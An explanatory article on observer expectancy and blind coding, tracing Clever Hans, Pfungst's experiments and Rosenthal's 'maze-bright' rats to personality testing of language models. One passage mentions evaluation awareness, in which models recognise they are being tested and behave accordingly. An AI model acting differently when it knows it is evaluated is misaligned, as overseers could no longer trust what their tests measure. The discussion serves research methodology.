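# Clever Hans, observer expectancy and blind coding, from animal behavior research to trait studies of language models

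## What expectancy effects are and where they enter a study

An expectancy effect is any change in a study's results caused by what the researcher expects to find. The researcher seldom intends it and often does not notice it. Psychologists began to study the problem systematically in the late 1950s, in experiments with people and laboratory rats. Expectancy effects occur in many kinds of animal behavior research, and the problem now also bears on the newer practice of giving personality tests to language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request.

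Attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language include an example of each of the three main routes. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) retell the history in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, ran a project to teach signs to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. When Terrace played back the project's videos, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make whichever sign suited the moment, so their expectations changed what Nim did.

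Collaborators regularly accused Francine Patterson, who raised the gorilla Koko and described herself as Koko's mother, of reading too much into Koko's signing. If they were right, Patterson had not changed Koko's movements but had recorded more meaning in them than another observer would have.

The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and the phrase became famous as evidence that an ape could combine words. Washoe may well have made both signs, and her observers may have read them correctly. But she signed often, the observers recorded what impressed them most, and nobody calculated how often two fitting signs would occur together by chance.

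### Handling, scoring and selection

The three routes are handling, scoring and selection. In handling, the researcher cues the subject or treats it differently, which changes its behavior. In scoring, the behavior stays the same, but the researcher's expectation changes how it is recorded. In selection, every record may be accurate, but the researcher's choice of which records to keep distorts the results.

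Errors in handling and errors in scoring can produce the same entry in a data sheet. A detection dog's handler announces when the dog has found explosives or narcotics. According to *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, a handler may unintentionally cue the dog to alert, or may call an alert when the dog has not given one. Both errors are recorded as "alert", so someone other than the handler has to watch the dog to tell them apart.

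Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, draw a similar line between biases that act on the subject's responses and biases that operate only "in the mind, in the eye, or in the hand of the scientist". They reserve the term expectancy effect for handling. The broader sense, which also includes scoring and selection, is closer to that of Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), who in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* group together all the ways researchers' expectations influence a study's outcome. It is also more practical for readers of published results, who see only the final number and cannot tell how expectations affected it.

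In observer bias, one kind of expectancy effect, the recording or scoring of a behavior shifts toward what the observer expects while the behavior itself stays the same. The purest case that Rosnow and Rosenthal recount has no living subject. Early in the twentieth century the French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of "N rays", and many other scientists reported seeing them. The physicist R. W. Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in Nancy, where an aluminum prism was supposed to bend the rays and an observer in a darkened room read out the positions at which they looked strongest. Wood reported in *Nature* in 1904 that he had secretly removed the prism in the dark and the readings had not changed. An experimenter's expectations cannot change how rays behave, so the whole effect came from the observers. The case also shows that agreement among observers is weak evidence when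 they all expect the same thing.

Selection is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Rosnow and Rosenthal point out that when an investigator discards an observation as a mistake, nobody else can disagree, because nobody else knows of it. The same is true of a study that found no effect and was never published.

Expectancy effects are more damaging than ordinary measurement error because they push results in one direction. Rosnow and Rosenthal compare a careful grocer, whose repeated weighings of the same grapes come out a little high or a little low, with one who keeps a thumb on the scale. The careful grocer's errors average out over many weighings, but the thumb adds weight to every one. A larger study therefore does not protect against an expectancy effect, and may only make a wrong result look more precise.

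### Cues, blinding and the size of an effect

A cue is any signal available to the subject, intended or not, that points to the expected response. A lean of the body or the order of the answers on a form can be a cue. The Clever Hans effect occurs when a subject succeeds by using cues from the questioner or the test situation instead of the ability being tested. It is named after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was responding to small movements of its questioners.

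A coder is a person or program that assigns scores or categories to behavior or text. If the coder also handles the animal, both the handling and the scoring can distort the same measurement.

Blinding means keeping from a person the information that would let expectations act, such as the correct answer, the group a subject belongs to, or the hypothesis. Blind coding is the special case in which the coder scores behavior or text without knowing which condition it came from. The word "blind" on its own therefore leaves open who did not know what, and when. *Reporting animal research*, which explains the ARRIVE 2.0 guidelines for papers on animal experiments, asks authors to state who knew the groups at four stages:

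- Allocation, when researchers assign animals to groups. Blinding here keeps them from steering the livelier animals into the favored group.
- Conduct of the experiment. Blinding here guards against differences in handling.
- Outcome assessment. Blinding here guards against shifts in scoring.
- Data analysis. Blinding here makes it harder to drop inconvenient animals from one group only.

Blinding can also fail partway through a study. Rosnow and Rosenthal note that subjects may reveal which group they are in. For example, if one group has just had a frightening experience, an experimenter who hasn't been told the groups may still see who is nervous.

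To judge whether an expectancy effect matters, one has to compare its size with the size of the effect that the study set out to find. Effect size is the difference between groups divided by the spread within them. For two groups the usual measure is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose one group of dogs averages 14 points on a boldness scale and another averages 12, with a standard deviation of 4 within each group. Then d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 2/4, or 0.5. As a rule of thumb, the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Because d has no units, it can be used to compare effects on rats in a maze with effects on pupils in a classroom. Significance tests are unsuited to this because their results also depend on the number of subjects, so even a trivial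 difference can be statistically significant in a large enough sample.

The dogs' boldness points are a trait score, a number meant to express a stable tendency of a subject. A language model's agreeableness score is another example. A score that changes with the person who gives the test, or with the formatting of the questions, may correctly record what happened in one session, but it does not describe a trait because it is not stable.

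### Effects that come from the subject's own beliefs

Two better-known effects resemble expectancy effects but start with the subject. The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behavior caused by knowing that they are in a study. Between 1924 and 1932, researchers at the Western Electric Company's Hawthorne works, near Chicago, varied lighting, rest periods and other conditions for women who assembled and inspected telephone parts. In one study, output reportedly rose when conditions improved and kept rising after the improvements ended. The researchers interviewed the six workers and concluded that they had worked harder because they felt flattered to be studied.

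That conclusion is doubtful even for Hawthorne. H. McIlvaine Parsons later found that the workers had known their output rates and had earned more when the rates went up, which could explain the rise in output without flattery. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected nineteen studies that set out to measure the effect in other settings, nearly all of them in health research. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence of it. Across the fourteen studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of the behavior were about 17 percent higher among people who were being studied. Across the five randomized trials in that group, the odds were only 6 percent higher, with a margin of error that included no effect. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that taking part in research can change behavior, but that the studies do not point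 to a single effect with a single mechanism.

Demand characteristics are the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to its subjects. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) included campus rumor, the wording of the invitation, the laboratory and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will guess that the researcher expects a change. Orne argued that volunteers want the study to succeed and try to be "good subjects". Acquaintances who had agreed to do him a favor typically asked "Why?" when he requested five push-ups, while those who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically asked "Where?" He also suspected that the cues work best when they are not too obvious, because subjects who are fully aware of what the experimenter wants may lean the other way to be honest.

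Blinding the experimenter does not remove demand characteristics. In one of Orne's hypnosis studies, which Rosnow and Rosenthal describe, students in one class were taught that hypnotized people develop rigidity in the dominant hand, a symptom that Orne had made up. Five of the nine volunteers from that class later showed it under hypnosis, and none from a comparison class did. The experimenter who tested them did not know which class each volunteer had attended.

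Expectancy effects are not always easy to separate from demand characteristics, because a subject may guess the hypothesis partly from the researcher's tone of voice. A workable test is to change what the researcher expects while giving subjects the same information. If the results change, there is an expectancy effect. If they change only when the subjects' information does, the source is a demand characteristic.

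### Subjects that cannot describe their own states

Demand characteristics in Orne's sense hardly arise with animals, since a rat presumably has no theory about the purpose of a maze. Animals do react to the people around them. Rosnow and Rosenthal mention a dog whose heart rate dropped dramatically whenever a certain experimenter was present. But the larger difficulty is interpreting the behavior afterward. A psychologist can ask a human volunteer what she felt and what she thought the study was about. Her answer may be unreliable (Orne described a "pact of ignorance", in which neither side wants to discover that the subject had guessed the hypothesis), but it is a second source. An animal can't give such an account, so the observer has to supply the interpretation.

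Nim's longest "sentence" shows how observers can interpret the same movements differently. It had sixteen signs but used only five different ones: give, orange, me, eat and you. An observer hoping for language could read it as an insistent request in words. Terrace proposed a more ordinary explanation, that apes had learned to keep producing signs for a thing until they got it.

Researchers who work with animals recognize the problem. *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias* (Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of delegates at a 2014 congress on applied animal behavior, taken before and after a talk and workshop on expectation bias. Of five types of observation, the delegates judged assessments of emotional state and of animal personality the most open to bias. They judged counts of behaviors from a predefined list, and ratings of physical or clinical condition,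 less open to it. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the susceptibility of a study with objective methods and no strong expectations at 3.0. The rating rose to 5.1 with subjective methods alone, 5.5 with strong expectations alone, and 8.2 with both.

These ratings are opinions, not measurements of bias. The delegates also believed that bias affected their own work less than their peers', which cannot be true of everyone. Still, the ratings agree with the conditions that *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* lists as inviting bias: a loosely defined variable, behavior that is hard to see, a subjective judgment, and an observer with a stake in the answer. A study of animal personality can easily meet all four.

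### How researchers test language models for traits

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and produces a continuation. Many systems divide the prompt in two. The system prompt holds standing instructions, usually from whoever set up the model, and the user prompt holds the current message or question. In trait studies, either part may contain a persona, a description of the character the model should adopt.

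Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Unsampled Truth* that the prompt is the measuring instrument and also helps define the respondent. This has no close parallel in work with people or animals, whose subjects exist independently of the test. A language model receives the persona, instructions, question and answer options as one block of text, with nothing to mark which part is supposed to matter. Schwager and colleagues use the term prompt artifact for a shift in answers caused by differences in the prompt that don't change its meaning, such as labeling the options A to E instead of 1 to 5.

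Repeated answers to one prompt also vary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives 50 percent to the answer "4", 30 percent to "3" and 20 percent to "5", ten runs will probably return a mixture. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely option. Researchers who want the whole distribution can repeat the question many times or, as Schwager and colleagues did, read the probabilities directly.

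The variation also lets researchers pick out striking replies that are rare. A reply that the model produces in one run out of a hundred will appear about ten times in a thousand runs, and a researcher could quote any of those ten. Summerfield and colleagues compare the selective use of model transcripts with the story of the "water bird", and recommend that researchers who present an example also state how often the behavior occurred.

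There are two usual ways to turn a model's output into a trait score:

- **Questionnaire items.** The model answers items from a human personality test, often one for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), on a scale of 1 to 5. A scoring key then combines the answers, as in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), and reverses items worded in the opposite direction, so that strong agreement with a statement about picking quarrels lowers the score for agreeableness. The scoring is plain arithmetic and leaves a coder little room for judgment. Most of the risk lies in the prompt.
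- **Scored free text.** The model writes something longer, such as advice or a story, and a coder judges how much of the trait the text shows. The coder may itself be a language model. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) contains a typical set of instructions for that job: a system prompt casts the model as a psychological text classifier and asks for a 1 if the trait is present in the text. A longer version also lists adjectives that go with each answer, so that the researcher's own picture of the trait becomes part of the scoring.

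Unlike a horse, a language model can describe itself in words, but these descriptions are of limited help because they also depend on the prompt. Models may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognize they are being tested and reveal this in what they say or do. This is the nearest counterpart to the Hawthorne effect. However, Summerfield and colleagues caution that a model's ability to distinguish test transcripts from ordinary conversations when asked does not establish that it recognizes its own situation.

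Expectancy effects can enter studies of animals and of language models in the same three ways, through handling, scoring and selection. In animal studies, handling includes the movements that Clever Hans responded to, the different treatment that experimenters give rats they believe to be bright, and the human signals that dogs and horses can follow. With language models, prompt wording can shift a questionnaire score, and an interviewer's questions can lead toward the expected reply. Scoring can be biased when an observer knows an animal's group, or when a model judge, a language model used as a coder, has information about where a text came from. Selection includes dropped trials, unpublished null results and hand-picked transcripts. Blind coding, checks of agreement between coders and automated tracking act on scoring and cannot undo a cue that has already changed the behavior. When studies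 without blinding report larger effects than blinded ones, any of the three routes may have contributed.

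## How Clever Hans read his questioners

The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that lived in Berlin with Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in his sixties. Around noon each day, von Osten showed Hans to visitors for free in a paved courtyard. Hans answered questions mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Von Osten had turned other subjects into numbers, so the horse also seemed to name musical notes and to spell, tapping first the row and then the column of each letter on a chart. Asked for the sum of two-fifths and one-half, he tapped 9 and then 10. Several well-known zoologists and horse experts said publicly that Hans had convinced them.

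Most of what we know about how Hans read his questioners comes from Pfungst (1911), who figured it out and described his tests one by one in *Clever Hans*. Pfungst worked at the Psychological Institute of the University of Berlin, whose director, Carl Stumpf, contributed an introduction and the official reports to the book.

### Four years of lessons

Von Osten taught Hans as he would have taught a child. He stood a wooden pin on the ground, said "Raise the foot! One!" and guided the horse's right forefoot with his hand until it gave a single tap. Then he put up two pins, and so on. To teach addition, he hid some pins under a cloth, let Hans tap the number in view, then lifted the cloth and said "and" with emphasis. He rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots and never used a whip.

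Pfungst reconstructed what the horse had learned instead. To follow the tapping, von Osten bent forward and watched the hoof. At the right number he straightened a little without noticing. Sometimes this startled Hans into stopping, and only then did Hans get a carrot. The pins and the spoken words kept changing, but the small movement at the last tap stayed the same, so Hans came to watch for it. As he succeeded more often, his teacher grew less tense and the movement shrank. Nobody observed the early lessons with this question in mind, so the account is partly guesswork, but it fits Pfungst's own observation that von Osten's movements became coarser again whenever the horse needed fresh training.

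### A commission that looked for tricks

Many people assumed that von Osten was signaling to Hans on purpose. In July 1904 Schillings, a zoologist who had traveled in Africa, arrived as a skeptic, found that Hans answered him too, and began to exhibit the horse himself. The same people then accused Schillings of deliberate signaling as well.

Thirteen men met on September 11 and 12 to examine the charge. They included Stumpf, the circus manager Paul Busch and the director of the Berlin zoo. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, while Busch, who knew the most about animal tricks, watched his behavior as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. In another series of tests, von Osten stood hidden behind the questioner and only called out now and then, and Hans still made very few errors.

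The commission reported that it had found no tricks, and it also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people wrongly concluded that its thirteen experts had certified a thinking horse. The commission had good evidence that the questioners were not cueing Hans on purpose, since he had answered respectable people in his owner's absence. But those people usually knew the answers and could have given them away without meaning to. Busch, a circus manager, could exclude only the signals that trainers used, because those were the ones he would have recognized. Stumpf later admitted that he had not expected movements at all. He had thought that any unintentional signs would be something like a faint whisper, since he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that a circus manager missed.

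In one of the commission's earlier tests, Schillings told Hans a number while von Osten was away, then left. Von Osten came back and asked the horse to do a calculation with it. In five attempts, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. The commission thought Schillings might have confused him by twice telling him to repeat the number for von Osten. Pfungst later suggested that people in the courtyard were still thinking of the number and that Hans had responded to one of them, but he never tested this and acknowledged that chance might have played a part.

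### Questions to which nobody knew the answer

Between October 13 and November 29, Stumpf, Pfungst and Erich von Hornbostel, who kept the records, worked with the horse about four times a week, at first in a canvas tent in the courtyard. Pfungst made friends with Hans and soon got answers as readily as von Osten did.

If Hans could calculate, it should not have mattered whether the questioner knew the answer. The investigators therefore alternated questions the questioner knew the answer to with questions nobody present knew the answer to. This also helped test von Osten's explanation that Hans failed because of his moods, since a bad mood would have affected his answers to both kinds of question.

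To test reading, the investigators held up number cards that only the horse could see, then showed each card again after the questioner had looked at it. When von Osten asked the questions, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10 if no person had seen the card, and tapped both numbers correctly once von Osten had seen them. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum.

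| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Nobody knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials correct | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Biased scoring can't explain the failures in the last column. Nobody knew the correct number while Hans was tapping, so nobody could have miscounted toward or away from it.

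The calendar test nearly misled the investigators. They named dates and asked Hans for the day of the week, and he got four out of fourteen right. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and happened to know the day for those four dates, all of them little more than a week or so away. When the investigators asked about more distant dates, which the keeper did not know, Hans failed. Pfungst concluded that in such a test the answer must be unknown to everyone present, including the questioner. Most bystanders did not affect the results, however. Once, when about twenty interested spectators knew the answers to twenty-one problems but the questioner did not, Hans solved only two. A bystander could give away an answer only if Hans was used to working with that person or taking food from him.

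### Blinders and the undecided trials

To find out whether Hans was responding to something he saw in the people around him, the investigators fitted him with blinders measuring 15 by 15 centimeters. The questioner stood at the horse's right, out of view, and asked for a number, then stepped forward into view and asked again. Hans answered correctly in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in two of the 35 (6 percent) in which he could not. He tried hard to look around the blinders, and in another eleven trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. The questioner knew the answer in both conditions, so the figures measure the effect of seeing him. Popular accounts often misreport them as the scores with questioners who did and did not know the answers.

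The investigators needed several attempts to get such a clear result. Von Osten first held a slate in front of his face, then tied a kind of bolster to the side of the horse's head, and then agreed to blinders that were too small and stuck out at a wide angle. With these, the investigators often could not tell what Hans had seen.

| Did Hans see the questioner? | Small blinders | Large blinders |
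|---|---|---|
| No | 24% of 25 trials correct | 6% of 35 |
| Undecided | 72% of 39 | 18% of 11 |
| Yes | 82% of 44 | 89% of 56 |

With the small blinders, the conclusion depends on how one codes the 39 undecided trials, in which it was unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. If they are set aside, Hans scored 24 percent without a view of the questioner and 82 percent with one, so sight clearly mattered. Von Osten instead counted them as trials in which Hans could not see. That adds 28 correct answers out of 39 to the 6 out of 25, which makes 34 out of 64, or about 53 percent. Hans scored 10 percent at most when nobody knew the answer, so a score of 53 percent without sight would mean that he was getting help through some other sense, or was thinking. Schillings had also run his own tests with small blinders and found about 50 percent correct.

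The larger blinders removed most of the ambiguity. If the eleven undecided trials with these blinders are also counted as unseen, the score rises only from 6 to 9 percent.

It is unclear who decided whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Pfungst mentions nothing that kept this person from knowing whether the answer was right. A coder who already suspected visual signs might have been more likely to call a trial undecided when Hans got it right, which could have inflated the difference found with the small blinders. There were too few undecided trials with the large blinders for this to matter much.

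### A nod too small to notice

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten jerked his head slightly upward, and Hans swung his foot back to its starting place. Von Osten then straightened up completely. If he stayed a little bent, Hans added one more tap with the left foot, which made the answer look especially confident.

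Pfungst estimated from later recordings of other people that von Osten's head jerked no more than a fifth of a millimeter. His wide-brimmed hat enlarged the movement by about half. Schillings moved four or five times as far, but nobody had noticed his movements either.

Several of Hans's apparent signs of intelligence were side effects of his questioners' posture. He tapped faster for large numbers because questioners bent lower for them, and the lower they bent, the faster he tapped. Ten taps took 5.2 seconds at the slightest bend Pfungst tried and 4.4 seconds at the deepest. This made it look as if Hans knew he had more taps to make. When the questioner's head jerk came a moment late, his hoof was already rising or falling and he had to stop it in midair, which looked as if he had noticed his own mistake.

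Hans picked out colored cloths from a row in much the same way, by walking in the direction the questioner faced. His errors show this. Of the 63 he made with von Osten, 73 percent were to the cloth next to the right one, whatever its color. Von Osten also called out "Wrong!" or "Blue!" when the horse reached for the wrong cloth, and Hans moved along the row until the calling stopped. He chose correctly in 37 percent of 103 trials without such help, and in 54 percent of all trials when those with calls are included.

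Expectation mattered because it controlled the questioner's head jerk. Pfungst had given this cue himself before he knew that it existed. On Pfungst's first visit, Schillings asked him to think of five small numbers, and Hans got one right and went one tap too far on three others. Pfungst later noticed that the result depended on how tensely he waited. When he wanted a 5, he got 6 with little concentration, 4 with more, and 5 with an amount in between. Schillings had long accepted von Osten's view that Hans knew no French, but one day he said "Dis deux" ("Say two") and Hans tapped twice. Schillings thought the horse must have picked up the language by ear and tried higher and higher French numbers. Hans got them right until sixty-six, where Schillings began to have doubts and Hans failed.

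### Timing the jerk

Critics objected that the head movement might follow the horse's last tap instead of causing it. To settle this, two observers started stopwatches together, usually at the third tap. The watches measured fifths of a second. One observer watched the questioner and stopped his watch at the head jerk. The other watched the horse and stopped his when Hans began to draw back his foot. If the jerk was the cue, the first watch should show the shorter time.

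By the percentages in Pfungst's book, the jerk came first in 52 of 58 trials with Schillings and in 27 of 28 with Pfungst himself. The results for von Osten, the most important questioner, were much less consistent.

| Observer of von Osten | Series | Trials | Jerk first | Foot first | Same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hornbostel | First | 9 | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| Von Hornbostel | Second | 15 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
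| Pfungst | First | 34 | 62% | 12% | 26% |
| Pfungst | Second | 17 | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Stumpf | First | 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Stumpf | Second | 27 | 48% | 22% | 30% |

Stumpf's first series wholly contradicted the prediction. Across all 110 trials, the jerk came first in 62, the foot came first in 26, and the watches showed the same time in the other 22. Pfungst argued that the observers needed practice to see such small movements, and he treated the second series as the true standard. His explanation is plausible because all three observers changed in the same direction. But he chose the standard after seeing both sets of results, and practice may also have taught the observers when they were supposed to see the movement.

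The timekeepers did not know which number the questioner wanted, because he wrote it down only after the trial. Von Osten and Schillings thought the watches were measuring the horse's speed, not their own movements. However, the timekeepers had to know which movement to look for, and they belonged to a small group that was defending a particular explanation. The average gap between the jerk and the horse's response was 0.45 seconds, or about two divisions on the watch. A timekeeper who pressed slightly early for the jerk could produce a gap of that size. The investigators exchanged watches, took turns watching the man and the horse, and later measured their own reaction times, which differed by a tenth of a second at most. These precautions address differences in reaction time but not expectation.

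Pfungst promised to use all his results, including those that disagreed with the majority. Yet he left thirteen trials out of the timing tables in which Hans answered correctly and the observer saw no jerk. He disclosed this and thought the observers had missed the movement, which is easy to believe for a movement of a fifth of a millimeter. But a skeptic would have counted those trials as possible evidence that Hans sometimes needed no jerk.

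### Why the conclusion survives

Pfungst could make the movements on purpose and see what the horse did, so he did not have to rely on the timing tests alone, which would not have convinced a careful skeptic.

Hans did nothing while Pfungst stood upright, whatever the question, but tapped when he stooped, even if Pfungst had asked nothing and was only bending down to make a note. Lowering his head alone set the horse tapping in 29 of 30 trials. In 26 other trials, Pfungst asked for one number and stayed bent past it. Asked for 13, Hans went on to 20, because Pfungst did not straighten up until then. Asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14. Hans also gave absurd answers on cue, pointing to the ground when asked where his head was. Pfungst repeatedly produced wrong answers on purpose to test his explanation, although some popular accounts say he never did.

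These trials show that the movement was enough to produce an answer, but Hans might also have been able to count without it. The earlier tests show that he relied on it, because he failed when he could not see the questioner and when nobody present knew the answer. Those results do not depend on anyone spotting or timing a tiny jerk, and the differences in his accuracy are far too large to come from a few miscounted taps.

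A distance test was consistent with this. Hans responded accurately to questioners up to three and a half meters away. Between four and four and a half meters he got only a third of the answers right, and beyond that he got none right. Von Osten asked most of the questions himself and believed that the investigators were testing the horse's hearing, so he had no reason to change how he stood or moved.

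Hans's admirers also argued that he had sometimes been right when the questioner was wrong. Count zu Castell asked him for the date on September 8, thinking it was the seventh, and Hans tapped eight times. Pfungst could find records of only seven such cases. He had experienced two himself, and attributed them to slack concentration, which made the jerk come a tap or two late. He thought the same cause very probable in two others and said the remaining three were too poorly documented to explain. Such lucky errors were rare among Hans's thousands of answers, but people remembered and repeated them.

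### Pfungst plays the horse

Only a few people might have made these movements, perhaps after copying von Osten, so Pfungst took the part of the horse in the laboratory. Twenty-five people, including children of five and six, took turns standing beside him and concentrating on a number. He tapped with his right hand until he thought he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same small jerk of the head, usually less than a millimeter, when he reached their number. None of them discovered what he was watching.

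The direction of the jerk depended on posture. People who had bowed their heads moved them up, and people who had tilted their heads back usually moved them forward. Pfungst concluded that when the tension of waiting ends, the head tends to return to the position that takes the least effort. This explains how strangers could work with Hans without instruction, since they all leaned forward to watch his hoof and their heads all moved up when he reached the number.

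Pfungst then asked twelve people to think of words such as "up", "left" or "yes", choosing from four or six each time, and tried to guess the word from movements of their heads and eyes. He was right in 73 percent of 350 trials, where blind guessing would have given at most about 25 percent. Because he did not know the word in advance, his own expectations could not have produced the matches. He gives no overall success rate for the number tests with twenty-five people, so those results are harder to judge.

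Besides watching for head movements, Pfungst recorded them in four people, using levers attached to their heads that drew on a revolving drum. The levers could register a movement of a tenth of a millimeter. In forty of these recordings, the upward jerk averaged one millimeter. Two of the four people knew roughly what he was looking for and were so anxious not to influence the result that they could no longer concentrate normally, which spoiled their performance. With Schillings, Pfungst's success rate fell from at least 75 percent to 23 percent.

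The answers could also change a questioner's signals. Pfungst asked one man to think of "left" or "right" and answered each time by raising his own arm for left and lowering it for right. At first the man's eyes moved left and right with his thoughts. After seven trials they were moving up and down, and he had not noticed the change. Questioners may have picked up some of their signals from Hans in the same way. Schillings and Pfungst had both been signaling "no" with a movement that matched the horse's own headshake rather than the one people naturally make at the thought of "no".

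### What von Osten saw

Pfungst thought it highly improbable that von Osten had trained the horse to follow signals on purpose. Von Osten lent the horse to strangers, asked for a scientific investigation, and never charged admission. According to Pfungst, he also turned down a vaudeville company's offer of 30,000 to 60,000 marks a month. Hans's mistakes are better evidence, because they don't require a judgment about von Osten's character. Hans made no mistakes with small numbers when Pfungst gave the signals deliberately, but about as many as with von Osten when Pfungst gave them involuntarily. If von Osten had been signaling on purpose, he should have done better, especially in front of an audience, where he once needed four attempts to get Hans to tap 20.

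Von Osten himself knew that Hans stopped tapping whenever the questioner stood up straight. He demonstrated this five times by telling the horse to count to 7 and straightening up at 5, and Hans stopped each time. Von Osten regarded this as a bad habit. When Hans failed the tests with blinders, von Osten was furious with him, but by the next day he believed in the horse as firmly as ever. After Stumpf told him the results, he forbade any more experiments, complaining that the inquiry was supposed to confirm his theories. He went on showing the horse, and visitors who knew about the movements still said they could not see any.

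The explanation did not end claims that horses could think. In Elberfeld, Karl Krall trained several more horses, including Muhamed, an Arabian stallion that seemed to extract cube roots. The psychologist Édouard Claparède thought the horses' abilities were genuine. The American psychologist Edmund Sanford believed Krall was sincere but compared his results to those that trainers and magicians get by deception.

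In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) described reviewing a manuscript in which one experimenter prepared each trial, presented the choices, watched the animal respond and recorded the response. He complained that too many such papers still get through peer review without proper controls for cueing. Other researchers do take precautions. In *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance*, which tested learning in horses, the experimenter who gave the rewards did not know in advance when the correct side would change. An experienced animal trainer also watched the team's posture and gaze while they tested the first six of sixteen horses.

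## Expectations that change how an animal is treated and performs

Hans's questioners gave away single answers they already knew. Researchers can also hold a general belief about an animal, for example that it comes from clever stock, and treat it accordingly for days or weeks. At the University of North Dakota, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave students false information about ordinary laboratory rats to test whether such a belief changes what an animal learns.

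### The "maze-bright" rats

In *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat*, Rosenthal and Fode (1963) gave each of twelve psychology students five randomly assigned rats from the same strain. They told six students that selective breeding had made their rats good at mazes ("maze-bright") and the other six that it had made theirs poor at mazes ("maze-dull").

Each student then trained the rats in a T-shaped maze, where a rat runs up the stem and turns into one of two arms. The darker arm always led to food and was on the left as often as on the right, so a rat could not succeed by always turning the same way.

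| Day | Correct runs per rat, "bright" | Correct runs per rat, "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.83 |
| Average | 2.32 | 1.54 |

The "bright" rats improved every day, while the "dull" ones improved until the third day and then got worse. The "dull" rats also refused to leave the start in 29 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent for the "bright" rats.

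Rosenthal repeated the experiment with Reed Lawson at Ohio State University and published the results in 1964. This time the students taught rats in a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal learns to work for food, usually by pressing a lever. Half the students believed their rats were "Skinner-box-bright" and half believed theirs were "Skinner-box-dull". The supposedly bright rats again did better over a series of learning trials.

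### Handling and the rival explanations

Rosenthal thought the students had handled the two groups differently. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (1968) that, after the maze experiment, students with "bright" rats described themselves as friendlier, more enthusiastic and less talkative with their animals, and said they handled them more, and more gently. A rat used to gentle handling is less likely to be afraid, and a frightened rat tends to freeze. The high rate of refusals among the "dull" rats fits this account well.

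The students' descriptions are weaker evidence than they look, because the students gave them at the end, when they already knew how their rats had done. A student whose rats had run well may have liked them for that reason and remembered being kind to them.

Unequal effort would also explain the refusals. A student who thinks an animal is hopeless may train it less carefully or wait less time for it to start. This changes the animal's performance, so it is a handling effect, but it requires no subtle communication between student and rat.

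Rosnow and Rosenthal report no evidence that students in either experiment falsified results, and conclude that the expectations affected the rats' actual performance. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because recording errors or invented data could have affected the results without changing the rats. It is hard to misread which way a rat turned in a two-armed maze, but someone has to decide when a motionless rat counts as having refused, and a student's belief in the label can affect that decision. A student could also have improved a few numbers without being detected.

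Chow (1994) suggested a motive. Beginning students who are told to reproduce an earlier finding may treat the expected number as a standard of competence and feel inadequate if they miss it. They would then watch their results anxiously, which differs from the unconscious influence Rosenthal had in mind.

### Changed animals or changed data

The psychologist Fiske asked whether expectancy effects change the organism or only the data. Spitz quoted the question in a 1999 history of the controversy over whether teachers' expectations raise children's intelligence. The remedy depends on the answer, because blind coding can correct biased scoring but not changes in the animal itself.

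To answer Fiske's question, a study needs two records of the same behavior, one made by the person who holds the expectation and one by a person or device without it. Suppose the students' notes put the "bright" rats 0.8 correct runs a day ahead, and a blind coder watching film of the same runs puts them 0.5 ahead. Then 0.5 of the gap must come from the rats and 0.3 from the students' scoring. The study would also have to keep every trial, since a student could otherwise drop the bad ones before either record existed. It would also have to film the handling outside the maze. If handling is the cause, the film should show the students treating the groups differently, and a fixed handling routine should shrink the gap.

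The published accounts of the maze experiment contain nothing like this second record. Rosenthal's experiments with people come closer.

In the photograph experiments, students showed volunteers pictures of faces with neutral expressions. The volunteers judged whether each person had recently experienced success or failure, on a scale from −10 to +10. Rosenthal and Fode told one group of students to expect an average of +5 and another to expect −5. The first group obtained an average of 4.05 and the second −0.95. All the students read out the same instructions, so they could have influenced the volunteers only through voice, face or posture. The effect fell by half when a screen separated student and volunteer.

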